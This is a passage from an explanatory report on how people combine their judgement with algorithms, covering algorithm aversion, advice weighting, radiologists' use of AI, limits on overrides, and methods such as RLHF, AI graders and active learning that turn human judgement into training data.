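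In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, including in two studies where the human forecasters' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Participants who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better than the human. Seeing the model's mistakes reduced confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing a person's larger mistakes reduced confidence in the person in only one.

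Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice. They measured how far people moved towards the advice they received:

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, people's reliance on it was 0.45 when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 0.30 when they thought people had.

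These findings conflict less than they seem to. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. People also chose the model less often when the alternative was their own judgement. When Logg and colleagues let participants choose which estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose the model's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Expertise mattered too. A group of 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made them less accurate.

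A typical gatekeeper is experienced, compares the algorithm with their own judgement, and regularly sees it fail. So the conditions that produce aversion are probably more common at work than those that produce appreciation. However, the experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) showed no sign that people discount AI just because it is AI. Forecasters gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 to both a personal AI and a human expert, though these estimates are imprecise (the expert's true weight could be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.71).

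Some refusals may also be reasonable. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field study of ride-sharing drivers by Liu and colleagues. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation about where to go if it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. Both are evidence about where the passengers are. A driver who considers this evidence isn't necessarily averse to algorithms, but may still give it the wrong weight.

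### Giving every recommendation the same weight

People often average an algorithm's forecast with their own. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) calls this "naïve advice weighting" when people use the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100, a manager forecasts 140, and the manager always settles on the midpoint, 120. If the manager forecast 140 because of a promotion missing from the algorithm's data, and sales reach 140, then 120 is 20 too low. If the 140 was only a hunch, and sales are 100, then 120 is 20 too high. The manager follows the algorithm too closely in the first case and not closely enough in the second.

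No constant weight solves this. If the manager gives his or her own forecast a weight of $w$, the error is $40(1-w)$ when there is a promotion and $40w$ when there isn't. If the two situations are equally common, the average error is 20 whatever $w$ is, so trusting the algorithm more only moves the errors from ordinary products to promoted ones. If one product in ten has a promotion, the average error is $4+32w$, which is 20 for a manager who weights the two forecasts equally and 4 for one who always accepts the algorithm's forecast. A manager who used 140 for the promoted products and 100 for all the others would make no errors.

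In Balakrishnan and colleagues' first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. They tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's using constant weights, which raised their prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, reduced their error by 25%. In a third, the researchers tried to stop people from averaging, so that only their private information would determine how far they departed from the algorithm. This reduced error by 34%.

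Listing the inputs takes little effort, and it makes sense that it works. A manager who sees that promotions aren't on the list knows to adjust the forecast when there is one, and a manager who sees that last year's sales are on it knows not to adjust for them again. The list has to be short enough to read, however, so it would be of little use to the loan officers whose lender's model has 20,000 variables.

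Transparency about an algorithm doesn't seem to reduce distrust much. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), it had little effect on whether people wanted an algorithm to make the decision. So transparency can help people who use an algorithm badly without persuading people who would rather not use it.

### Radiologists who counted the X-ray twice

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, patient histories helped radiologists but AI predictions didn't, which shows how professionals can misjudge what an algorithm adds. The 227 radiologists assessed past patients using the chest X-ray alone, or the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five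 experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but no closer on average to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the patient's history reduced the gap between their estimates and that verdict by 4.0%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

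The average effect of the AI combines gains and losses. High-confidence predictions that a condition was absent improved radiologists' assessments, while low-confidence predictions made them worse. The AI's predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed the assessments of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

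To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared estimates that the same radiologist made for the same patient with and without the AI, and fitted this rule:

$$\log(\text{final odds})=w_H\log(\text{own odds})+w_A\log(\text{AI's evidence})$$

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give their own view and the AI's evidence a weight of 1 each, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The radiologists gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. They also behaved as if the AI's evidence were entirely independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

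An invented example shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an image and estimates a 40% chance of disease. The AI estimates 30% from the same image. Because 30% is twice the usual rate, the radiologist sees it as further evidence of disease. Treated as independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by about 2.4, and with the weights above, the radiologist's estimate would rise to about 47%. But if the AI's estimate already accounts for the shadow, and for other details that make disease less likely, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate instead.

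Giving the AI more weight would make this mistake worse. If the radiologist gave both terms a weight of 1 and still ignored the overlap, the estimate would be 62%. Telling reviewers to trust the AI could therefore do harm unless they also learn to allow for the evidence they share with it. Amin and colleagues predicted harm in their theoretical model from this kind of double counting, which appears here among practising professionals.

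The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray. They had read this in the instructions, seen 50 examples of its output, and answered comprehension questions. Knowing an algorithm's inputs isn't always enough. People can learn from a list of inputs what the algorithm lacks, which is what Balakrishnan and colleagues' participants needed, but not how much to discount the information they share with the algorithm. Knowing the AI's inputs may still have helped the radiologists somewhat, but the experiment couldn't test this because every group was told them.

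Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating their roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Separation would have lost little accuracy here. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the AI would rate the patient with the condition as higher risk 85% of the time, compared with 88% for an ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist.

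### Finding out which problem a reviewer has

An organisation that records first judgements on a sample of cases can calculate how much weight each reviewer gives to the algorithm's advice. It should do this separately for cases where the reviewer has noted a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks and for cases where they haven't. The invented figures below illustrate what to look for.

| | Weight on advice with a special fact | Weight on advice without one |
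|---|---|---|
| Distrusts the algorithm | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Uses constant weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses private information well | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A distrustful reviewer and a good one look the same in cases where they know a special fact, but they act differently when they know nothing unusual. If a reviewer starts giving the algorithm less weight shortly after it has made an embarrassing mistake, that also points to distrust, unless the mistake revealed a fault that is still there.

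Double counting is harder to detect. One sign is that reviewers become too confident when the algorithm agrees with them. If they say they are 95% sure in those cases but are right only 80% of the time, they are probably treating its agreement as a separate opinion.

### Reducing distrust

Showing people their own record can make them more willing to rely on an algorithm. Dargnies and colleagues had 754 managers choose whether to leave hiring decisions to an algorithm. When managers were told how well their own hiring decisions had turned out, the share who delegated rose from 34% to 50%. Overconfidence seems to have been a large part of the problem, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also found in the fact-checking experiment.

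This result is somewhat at odds with Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, in which people who saw the results of their own forecasts were not significantly less likely to rely on themselves. Perhaps an overall score is harder to explain away than a series of separate misses, though this is only a guess. An organisation that tries feedback should probably show reviewers their own total and the algorithm's on the same cases, because seeing the algorithm's individual errors one after another is what put people off it. It should also expect only a partial effect, since half of the managers still kept the decision.

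*Paying for accuracy* may help as well. The *Management Science* introduction describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people estimated the prices of Airbnb lodgings. They relied more on an algorithm's advice, and tried harder, when their pay depended on how well they did. Describing the algorithm as incorporating human expertise also increased reliance, especially among people on fixed pay. An organisation could honestly describe many algorithms this way, including any that learned from its own reviewers.

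Another remedy is to let people adjust the algorithm's forecasts slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They could use a statistical model, which was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own.

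People didn't need much freedom to adjust a model's forecasts in order to use it. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by less than 5 on average, and in a later study the size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people used the model. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who could adjust the model kept more confidence in it after it made mistakes. Over time, people whose adjustments were limited did better than those who could change the forecasts as much as they liked.

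The benefit came from getting more people to use the model. The model used all the facts that participants had about each student, so there was little reason to expect their adjustments to improve its forecasts. An organisation that can require its staff to start from the algorithm's forecast may have less to gain from allowing adjustments. The experiment also couldn't test how much harm a limit on adjustments does when someone knows something important that the model doesn't. A person who knows that a student was ill on the day of the test may need to change the forecast by more than 10 percentiles. Letting people replace a few forecasts completely would suit that kind of knowledge better, and it made people almost as willing to use the model as the 10-percentile cap did.

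### Asking for information instead of a decision

If reviewers have useful knowledge but combine it badly, the organisation can collect the knowledge and combine it itself. Flicker's FIND method does this for stock by turning the manager's forecast into a range of likely sales and using that range to set the order. The method did better than managers' own orders.

For example, suppose that when a manager has forecast 140, sales have been spread evenly between 100 and 160, so the forecast was 10 too high on average. If each unit short costs the shop 3 and each unit left over costs 1, the shop should order enough to meet demand three times out of four, because $3/(3+1)=0.75$. The right order is therefore 145. That figure uses the manager's knowledge, but the manager didn't have to correct the forecast or work out how much spare stock to carry, which people tend to do badly.

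*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking an even narrower question: how much should the algorithm change its forecast to account for information you have and it doesn't use? In the earlier example, the manager would answer 40 when there is a promotion and 0 when there isn't. The paper proves, for simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast when people's answers contain random error. This is plausible because a complete forecast also includes the manager's rough guesses about things the algorithm has already measured. But the question relies on people to answer 0 when they have only a hunch.

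A third approach is to give the reviewer no prediction to average with. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study algorithms that pick out the few facts that matter most in each case and leave the conclusion to a person. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss from wrong estimates by more than half, compared with always showing the same facts. But the simulated decision-makers combined the facts consistently, which real experts often fail to do, as the contests with formulas showed. Unless the experts' private information is very good, this approach could easily lose more accuracy than it gains.

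### Taking away the right to override

Some reviewers will keep making harmful overrides whatever the organisation tries. The organisation can then take away their power to override. One objection is that tighter limits also restrict the best reviewers, such as the minority of bail judges who improved on the algorithm.

Suppose ten reviewers each make 100 overrides a year. Two of them are right in 70 cases out of 100, and the other eight are right in 40. If a good override gains as much as a bad one loses, the results are:

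| Who can override | Good overrides minus bad ones |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −80 |
| Everyone, up to 50 times each | −40 |
| Nobody | 0 |
| Only the two good reviewers | +80 |

If reviewers don't choose their overrides any better when they have fewer, the limit of 50 halves both the harm the eight reviewers do and the good the other two do, so it is worse than a complete ban. Removing override rights from only those eight is much better than either, provided the organisation can identify them.

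That depends on how much reviewers differ. Suppose the organisation checks 25 random overrides by each person and withdraws the right to override from anyone who was correct in fewer than 13. A reviewer who is correct 70% of the time would lose that right only about 2% of the time, and one who is correct 40% of the time would keep it about 15% of the time. The expected result is about +54, most of the possible gain. But a reviewer who is correct 55% of the time would lose the right in almost a third of such checks. Differences among the bail judges were hard to detect even with hundreds of cases each, so many organisations won't be able to assess individual reviewers this way.

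Organizations may do better to restrict overrides by type of case, because they can then pool everyone's results. A retailer with results like those of the car-parts shops could let all its merchants adjust forecasts for new products but not for established, low-margin ones. On the restricted products, this would still block a merchant who knows that a rival shop is closing next week. The retailer could therefore accept an override there if the merchant names a specific fact missing from the algorithm's inputs and a second person agrees. This requirement needn't suppress every good objection. Hotline staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides and still resisted many of the faulty scores.

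Reviewers who fear losing the right to override may also stop objecting, which would bring back the problem of people approving decisions they doubt. It is therefore safer to judge them on the share of their overrides that were right than on how many they made. Those who lose the right should keep recording what they would have decided. Otherwise the organisation won't find out whether they have improved, or whether it was wrong about them.

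## Turning human judgement into training data

A reviewer's past decisions can also serve as training data for an algorithm. The simplest method is to fit an equation that predicts what a particular expert would decide, and such an equation often does better than the expert.

### A model of the expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied how 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 psychiatric patients, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that person's ratings, without using the true diagnoses.

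For 25 of the 29, the weighted sum predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. On average, the correlation with the true diagnosis rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. Even when Goldberg fitted the equations to only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, 72% of the equations predicted better than the psychologist they were based on.

The equation wins because it is consistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same scores differently on Tuesday and on Friday, and that variation can only make the ratings less accurate. Goldberg splits the correlation between an expert's ratings and the truth into two parts:

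$$r_{\text{expert}}=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\qquad\qquad r_{\text{model}}=G\,R_e$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the truth, $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's ratings, and $G$ is how closely the two sums agree. $C$ measures any insight in the expert's ratings that a weighted sum can't express, such as an informative combination of scores. For the average psychologist, $G$ was 0.68 and $R_e$ was 0.46, and their product is the model's 0.31. Multiplying by the psychologist's $R_s$ of 0.77 reduces this to 0.24, and the extra insight added less than 0.05 to the psychologist's result.

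The idea that the equation captures the expert's wisdom and removes the noise gives the expert's weights too much credit, as Dawes (1979) shows in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He compared the models with equations that weighted everything equally, and with equations whose weights were random apart from the sign, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The figures are average correlations with the true values.

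| Task | Experts | Models of the experts | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

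In every case the models beat the experts, and weighting the facts equally beat the models. The experts contributed their knowledge of which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored various features, and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation that used the doctors' scores for the features did predict survival.

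Dawes knew of one published study in which people outperformed the models of their judgement. In that study, by Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for their models. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and 72% of the models outperformed their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time, without any modelling.

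Goldberg intended the method, fitting an equation to experts' judgements, for jobs where outcomes aren't known soon enough to train on. When outcomes are available, fitting the equation to them is usually better. A model of the experts also keeps their consistent mistakes. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical model, but required all 29 to judge every case. Modelling that average gained nothing because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

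### What the model leaves out

Goldberg's psychologists saw only the 11 scores, so the equations could include all the information they had. A loan officer who visits an applicant's bakery can also see the queue at the counter, which isn't in the applicant's recorded details. A model fitted to those details and the officer's decisions will treat the officer's response to the queue as noise.

Whether this loss matters depends on the expert. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the lower-skill judges did worse than a model of their own habits, but the higher-skill judges did better than a model of theirs. An organisation that plans to replace an expert with a model of that expert should first compare how well the two perform.

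Having the expert write down what they notice can often reduce the loss too. If the officer scores how busy each shop is from 1 to 5, the model can use the score. This arrangement worked for the Hodgkin's biopsies, where people scored what they saw and an equation combined the scores.

When an expert can't say what they noticed, their overall judgement can still be used as an input. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose using it to separate cases that the algorithm can't distinguish. Suppose 200 past borrowers all had a predicted default risk of 30%, and an officer had a good feeling about half of them. If 20% of that half defaulted and 40% of the others did, the officer's feeling helped predict default. The system should then predict a 20% risk for similar borrowers the officer feels good about and 40% for the rest. If both halves defaulted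 at the same rate, the system should ignore the officer's feeling for such cases.

### Labels and how many to collect

Labelling suits tasks with a short right answer, such as whether a message is a threat. The organisation writes down what each label means, has people label a trial batch, rewrites the instructions where the labellers disagree for no good reason, and then collects the remaining labels. It also mixes in some cases with known answers to measure how accurate each person is.

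Several labels per case are better than one because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$$

Five people would reach 94.2%. The organisation can get the same result as with three labels per case by asking two people and bringing in a third only when they disagree. This happens in 32% of cases, so the organisation pays for an average of 2.32 labels per case instead of 3.

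Shared mistakes are harder to remove. Suppose everybody gets one case in ten wrong, perhaps because the instructions are wrong about it, and each person is right 80% of the time overall. The majority of three is then right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more labellers could not raise it above 90%. If people always make the same mistakes, the second and third labels do not improve accuracy.

Majority voting also ignores differences in skill. If one labeller is right 95% of the time and two others are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.4% of the time, slightly less often than the best labeller alone. If people make mistakes independently and both answers are equally common, the best weight for each person's vote on a yes-or-no question is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is that person's accuracy. The best labeller then gets a weight of 2.94 and the other two get 1.39 each, so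 they can't outvote the best one even when they agree.

### Demonstrations and corrections

For some tasks, people can produce training data more easily by doing the work than by labelling examples. Good customer service is hard to teach by labelling sentences, but an experienced agent can answer customers while the system records each situation and what the agent did. The algorithm then learns to predict the agent's action. This method suits tasks where the output is long or the skill is hard to put into words.

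Imitation becomes less reliable when a task has many steps. An algorithm that departs from the expert's course at 1% of steps has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps. It may then reach a situation the expert never faced, and so never demonstrated how to handle. The usual remedy is to let the algorithm act under supervision and have the expert show what they would do in the situations it reaches.

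People can also correct an algorithm by editing a faulty output, such as a draft letter. Corrections suit algorithms that are already nearly right, because changing one wrong paragraph takes less time than writing the whole letter. Each edit also produces a comparison without extra work, since the edited version is presumably better than the draft.

People who label data with a model's help can leave its mistakes in. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) describes a study of 18 clinicians who annotated medical text with a model's suggestions in front of them. They corrected some of the model's errors but took less initiative themselves. If the organisation retrains the model on these annotations, the remaining errors will be labelled as correct answers in its training data.

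The paper suggests adjusting the training for errors that people let through. Planting errors on purpose can show how often this happens. If 20 of 100 suggestions are wrong and people fix 14 of those and keep the rest, 80 of the 86 suggestions they keep are right. Training should then treat an accepted suggestion as about 93% likely to be correct. The adjustment won't recover what the clinicians failed to add, so a person still needs to do some cases without seeing any suggestions.

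### Comparisons and reinforcement learning from human feedback

People who can't say whether an answer deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 can often say which of two answers is better. Comparisons therefore suit tasks where quality is a matter of degree. They are the basis of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots:

1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the developer trains the chatbot to imitate them.
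2. The chatbot produces two or more answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the better ones.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that fits those choices.
4. The chatbot answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.
5. People compare answers from the improved chatbot, and the developer updates the reward model, which may be unreliable on kinds of answer that were missing from the earlier comparisons.

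The link between scores and choices is usually this formula, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of answers A and B:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If answer A's score is 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. In training, the penalty for each comparison is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scored the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower, so training gradually moves the scores towards people's choices.

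Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A high score therefore means that people would prefer an answer to the alternatives, not that the answer is good. If all the answers to a medical question were wrong, one of them would still get the highest score.

Step 4 usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot that came out of step 1. The training maximises

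$$\mathbb{E}[s]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the new chatbot, $\pi_0$ is the old one, and KL is a standard measure of how much their answers differ. If training reached the exact optimum, an answer that scored 1 point higher than another would become $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely relative to it as before. With $\beta=1$ that is 2.7 times, and with $\beta=0.5$ it is 7.4 times. A small $\beta$ gets more out of the reward model when its scores are right and does more damage when they are wrong.

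RLHF is attractive because a limited number of human choices can guide a very large number of adjustments. This is possible because the reward model scores answers in place of people, so nobody has looked at most of the answers it rewards.

### Written criteria and AI graders

A comparison shows which answer an expert preferred but not why. In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly supplemented comparisons with criteria that experts write in advance. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might assign 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about current medicines, and −8 for recommending a dose that could do harm. An AI grader checks the answer against each item, and the total becomes the reward. This works best when a question has no single right answer but experts can name the parts of a good one. Another doctor can also easily inspect the list and object to it.

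The idea is close to Dawes's, with experts choosing what to look for and a machine adding up the scores. In an example Dawes gives, Denver's police wanted to replace their handgun bullets in 1974, and each side of a public dispute brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against a particular bullet. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman separated the question of what mattered from the question of how each bullet performed. Policymakers named three criteria, which were stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, and the ballistics experts rated each bullet on them. Because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. The bullet with the best total had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city council adopted it.

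AI graders can also learn to grade without new human labels. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) starts with artificial pairs of answers in which the better answer is already known. The grader writes several assessments of each pair, the method discards those with the wrong verdict, and the grader trains on one of the rest. The improved grader then repeats the cycle, producing new training data each time. But an assessment can reach the right verdict for a bad reason and still pass the filter.

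Examples of reasoning seem to help more than verdicts alone. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), graders that learned from another model's written reasoning before reinforcement learning showed less bias than graders that learned only from the verdicts. Results also depended on which model supplied the reasoning.

Someone still has to check that the grader agrees with people. *AskALCF* (2026), about a support system for users of high-performance computers, describes a careful way to do this for an AI diagnostic of support conversations. The developers tested changes to the diagnostic against a fixed set of expert labels, accepting three and rejecting nine. On conversations they had kept separate, its agreement with the experts rose from 35 of 52 turns (67%) to 40 of 52 (77%), though a gain of five turns could be partly luck. The finding more useful to other projects is that rewording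 that didn't change the meaning still altered 9 of 171 verdicts in one run and 11 in another. The developers therefore accepted a change only if it improved cases they had named beforehand and left a set of control cases stable.

### Learning from overrides

Overrides look like free corrections, but an override by itself is a poor label. The reviewer may have been wrong, and even a good override can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a manager raises the forecast for brake pads from 100 to 140 because a rival shop has closed. An algorithm that learns only from the new figure will go on ordering too many brake pads in towns where the rival is still open. To learn from the case properly, the organisation needs a fuller record:

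| What to record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and the inputs behind it | Order 100; last year's sales | Reproducing what the algorithm did |
| The change | Order 140 | Measuring how far the person departed from it |
| The reason, as a fact with a source | Rival closed on Friday; supplier phoned | Finding inputs the algorithm should have |
| The outcome | 135 customers wanted one | Judging whether the change was right |
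| The chance that this case had of being reviewed | 5% | Correcting for unreviewed cases |

When the outcome is known, the algorithm should learn from it, and an override is useful mainly for the reviewer's reason. If reviewers give "rival closed" as the reason for dozens of good overrides, the organisation can add a feed of shop closures to the algorithm's inputs. The organisation should record approvals too, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reviewer may have approved without reading.

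Reviewed cases usually aren't typical, so the training has to correct for how they were chosen. Suppose an algorithm handles 10,000 cases. People review all 1,000 that it is unsure about and a random 5% of the other 9,000, which makes 450. They find 200 errors in the first group and 9 in the second. Taken together, the reviewed cases have an error rate of 14.4%, which is far too high for the whole. Each of the 450 had a 1-in-20 chance of review, so each should count 20 times:

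$$\frac{200+9\times20}{10{,}000}=3.8\%$$

The same weights apply when the organisation retrains the algorithm. Without them, the algorithm learns mostly from unusual cases and may get worse at ordinary ones. But large weights amplify the effect of chance. Nine errors in the sample are compatible with about 80 to 340 errors among the 9,000, so a 5% sample is somewhat small here.

Reweighting the data cannot solve the selective labels problem for cases that had no chance of producing an outcome, such as a kind of report that hotline staff never investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning from experts' judgements in such cases, provided the experts agree with each other, and from outcomes in the rest.

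Since only one person usually decides each report, the researchers have to infer whether the staff agree. They train a model to predict the staff's decisions and look for cases where it gives one decision a very high probability. They then calculate how much each staff member's past decisions contributed to that prediction. If many people's decisions contributed, the staff probably agree. If the prediction comes mostly from the decisions of one person, who perhaps works all the night shifts, it may only reflect that person's habit.

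The method also helps when an algorithm's target is too narrow. The algorithms in use at child-protection hotlines predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, but a child can be at risk, and a visit can help, even when foster care is not a prospect. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff consistently treated some reports as high-risk when a model predicting foster-care placement did not. Learning from both staff decisions and placement outcomes made predictions for such reports significantly more precise. The researchers warn that experts can agree because they share a prejudice, and that the records alone can't rule this out. Somebody who knows the work has to decide whether the algorithm should copy the experts' agreement.

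### Asking for an adjustment

A person's reason for overriding an algorithm is most useful when it comes with an estimate of how much the forecast should change. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose getting this estimate by asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use. The system can then learn from past cases how far to trust each answer.

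The advantage over asking for a complete forecast comes from random error. In this example, private information shifts demand by an amount with a variance of 400. A person who gives a complete forecast makes random errors with a variance of 300 in handling the facts that the algorithm also has, and of 100 in handling the private ones. A person who gives only the adjustment makes just the second kind. The best the system can do is scale each answer down according to how noisy it is:

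| Question | Weight on the person's answer | Variance still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| "What will demand be?" | 400 / (400 + 300 + 100) = 0.5 | 200 |
| "How much should the forecast change?" | 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8 | 80 |

If people made no random errors, the two questions would work equally well. If their random errors about the private facts were much larger, with a variance of 1,200 instead of 100, both questions would do badly (316 and 300), and the choice would hardly matter. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong found support for these predictions in controlled experiments with students and online workers. The narrower question should therefore help most when the private fact is clear, such as a signed order, and the rest of the forecast is complicated.

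### Choosing what to ask the trainer

An expert's time is usually too expensive to spend on random cases, so in *active learning* the algorithm chooses the cases from which it would learn most. *Prioritising references for systematic reviews with RobotAnalyst* describes how this works for researchers who have to find relevant studies in a large collection of references. They screen a first batch, the software trains a classifier on their decisions, the classifier suggests what to screen next, and the software uses the new decisions to improve the classifier.

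The simplest rule for choosing is to ask about the cases where the algorithm is least sure. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no answer is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

in bits, which is 1 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.29 when $p=0.95$. But an algorithm can be unsure for two reasons, and only one of them is worth an expert's time. To tell them apart, the organisation can train several versions of the algorithm on different parts of the data. If they all put a case at 0.5, it may simply be a toss-up, and one more answer won't settle the next such case. If half put it at 0.95 and half at 0.05, the answer will show which half is wrong. The expected gain is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the versions, which is 0 in the first situation and $1-0.29=0.71$ bits in the second.

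How much an algorithm can learn from an answer depends on the form of the question as well as the case. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), people taught a classifier which words are positive or negative. For one kind of question, they saw a set of words, picked the most positive or most negative one, and gave its label. With four words there are eight possible answers, so a reply can carry up to 3 bits, compared with 1 for an ordinary label. The expected time was $4.01+0.63n$ seconds for $n$ words, or about 6.5 seconds for four. By that formula, doubling the set to eight words would raise the limit to 4 bits but take about 9 seconds, so the maximum information per second would stop rising. This was a very simple task, and a radiologist comparing scans would need much longer for each additional one.

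Deferral sends a case to a person to get that case right, whereas active learning does so to improve the algorithm's later decisions. If a scan is blurred, for example, the algorithm may learn nothing new from it, even though the radiologist will certainly read it more accurately.

The loop can also leave some of the model's mistakes undetected. *Iterative guided machine learning-assisted systematic literature reviews* describes a process in which people check the articles that a model predicts to be relevant, and the model is retrained on the corrected predictions. The process stops when few new predictions appear and people reject those that do. People therefore see the model's false alarms but not the relevant articles it misses, just as a doctor who takes biopsies only from patients flagged by a machine doesn't see the cases it misses. Screening a random sample of the articles the model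 rejected before stopping would reveal such misses. The organisation should also measure accuracy on a random set of cases, because those chosen for labelling are harder or stranger than usual.

### Teaching in both directions

In all these methods the person teaches and the algorithm learns, but in Te'eni and colleagues' Fusion system each learns from the other. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023) describes how Fusion was developed with experts who classified messages about drug trafficking and hacker attacks. In each cycle, the expert and the model both revise their criteria for each category.

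Both improved over eight cycles, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the exchange of feedback caused the improvement. People get better at most tasks with practice, and a classifier gets better with more labelled examples. There is also little research of this kind. Punzi and colleagues, in their survey of ways to combine people and algorithms, selected 100 papers on algorithms that decline cases or pass them to a person, and 15 on people and algorithms learning together.

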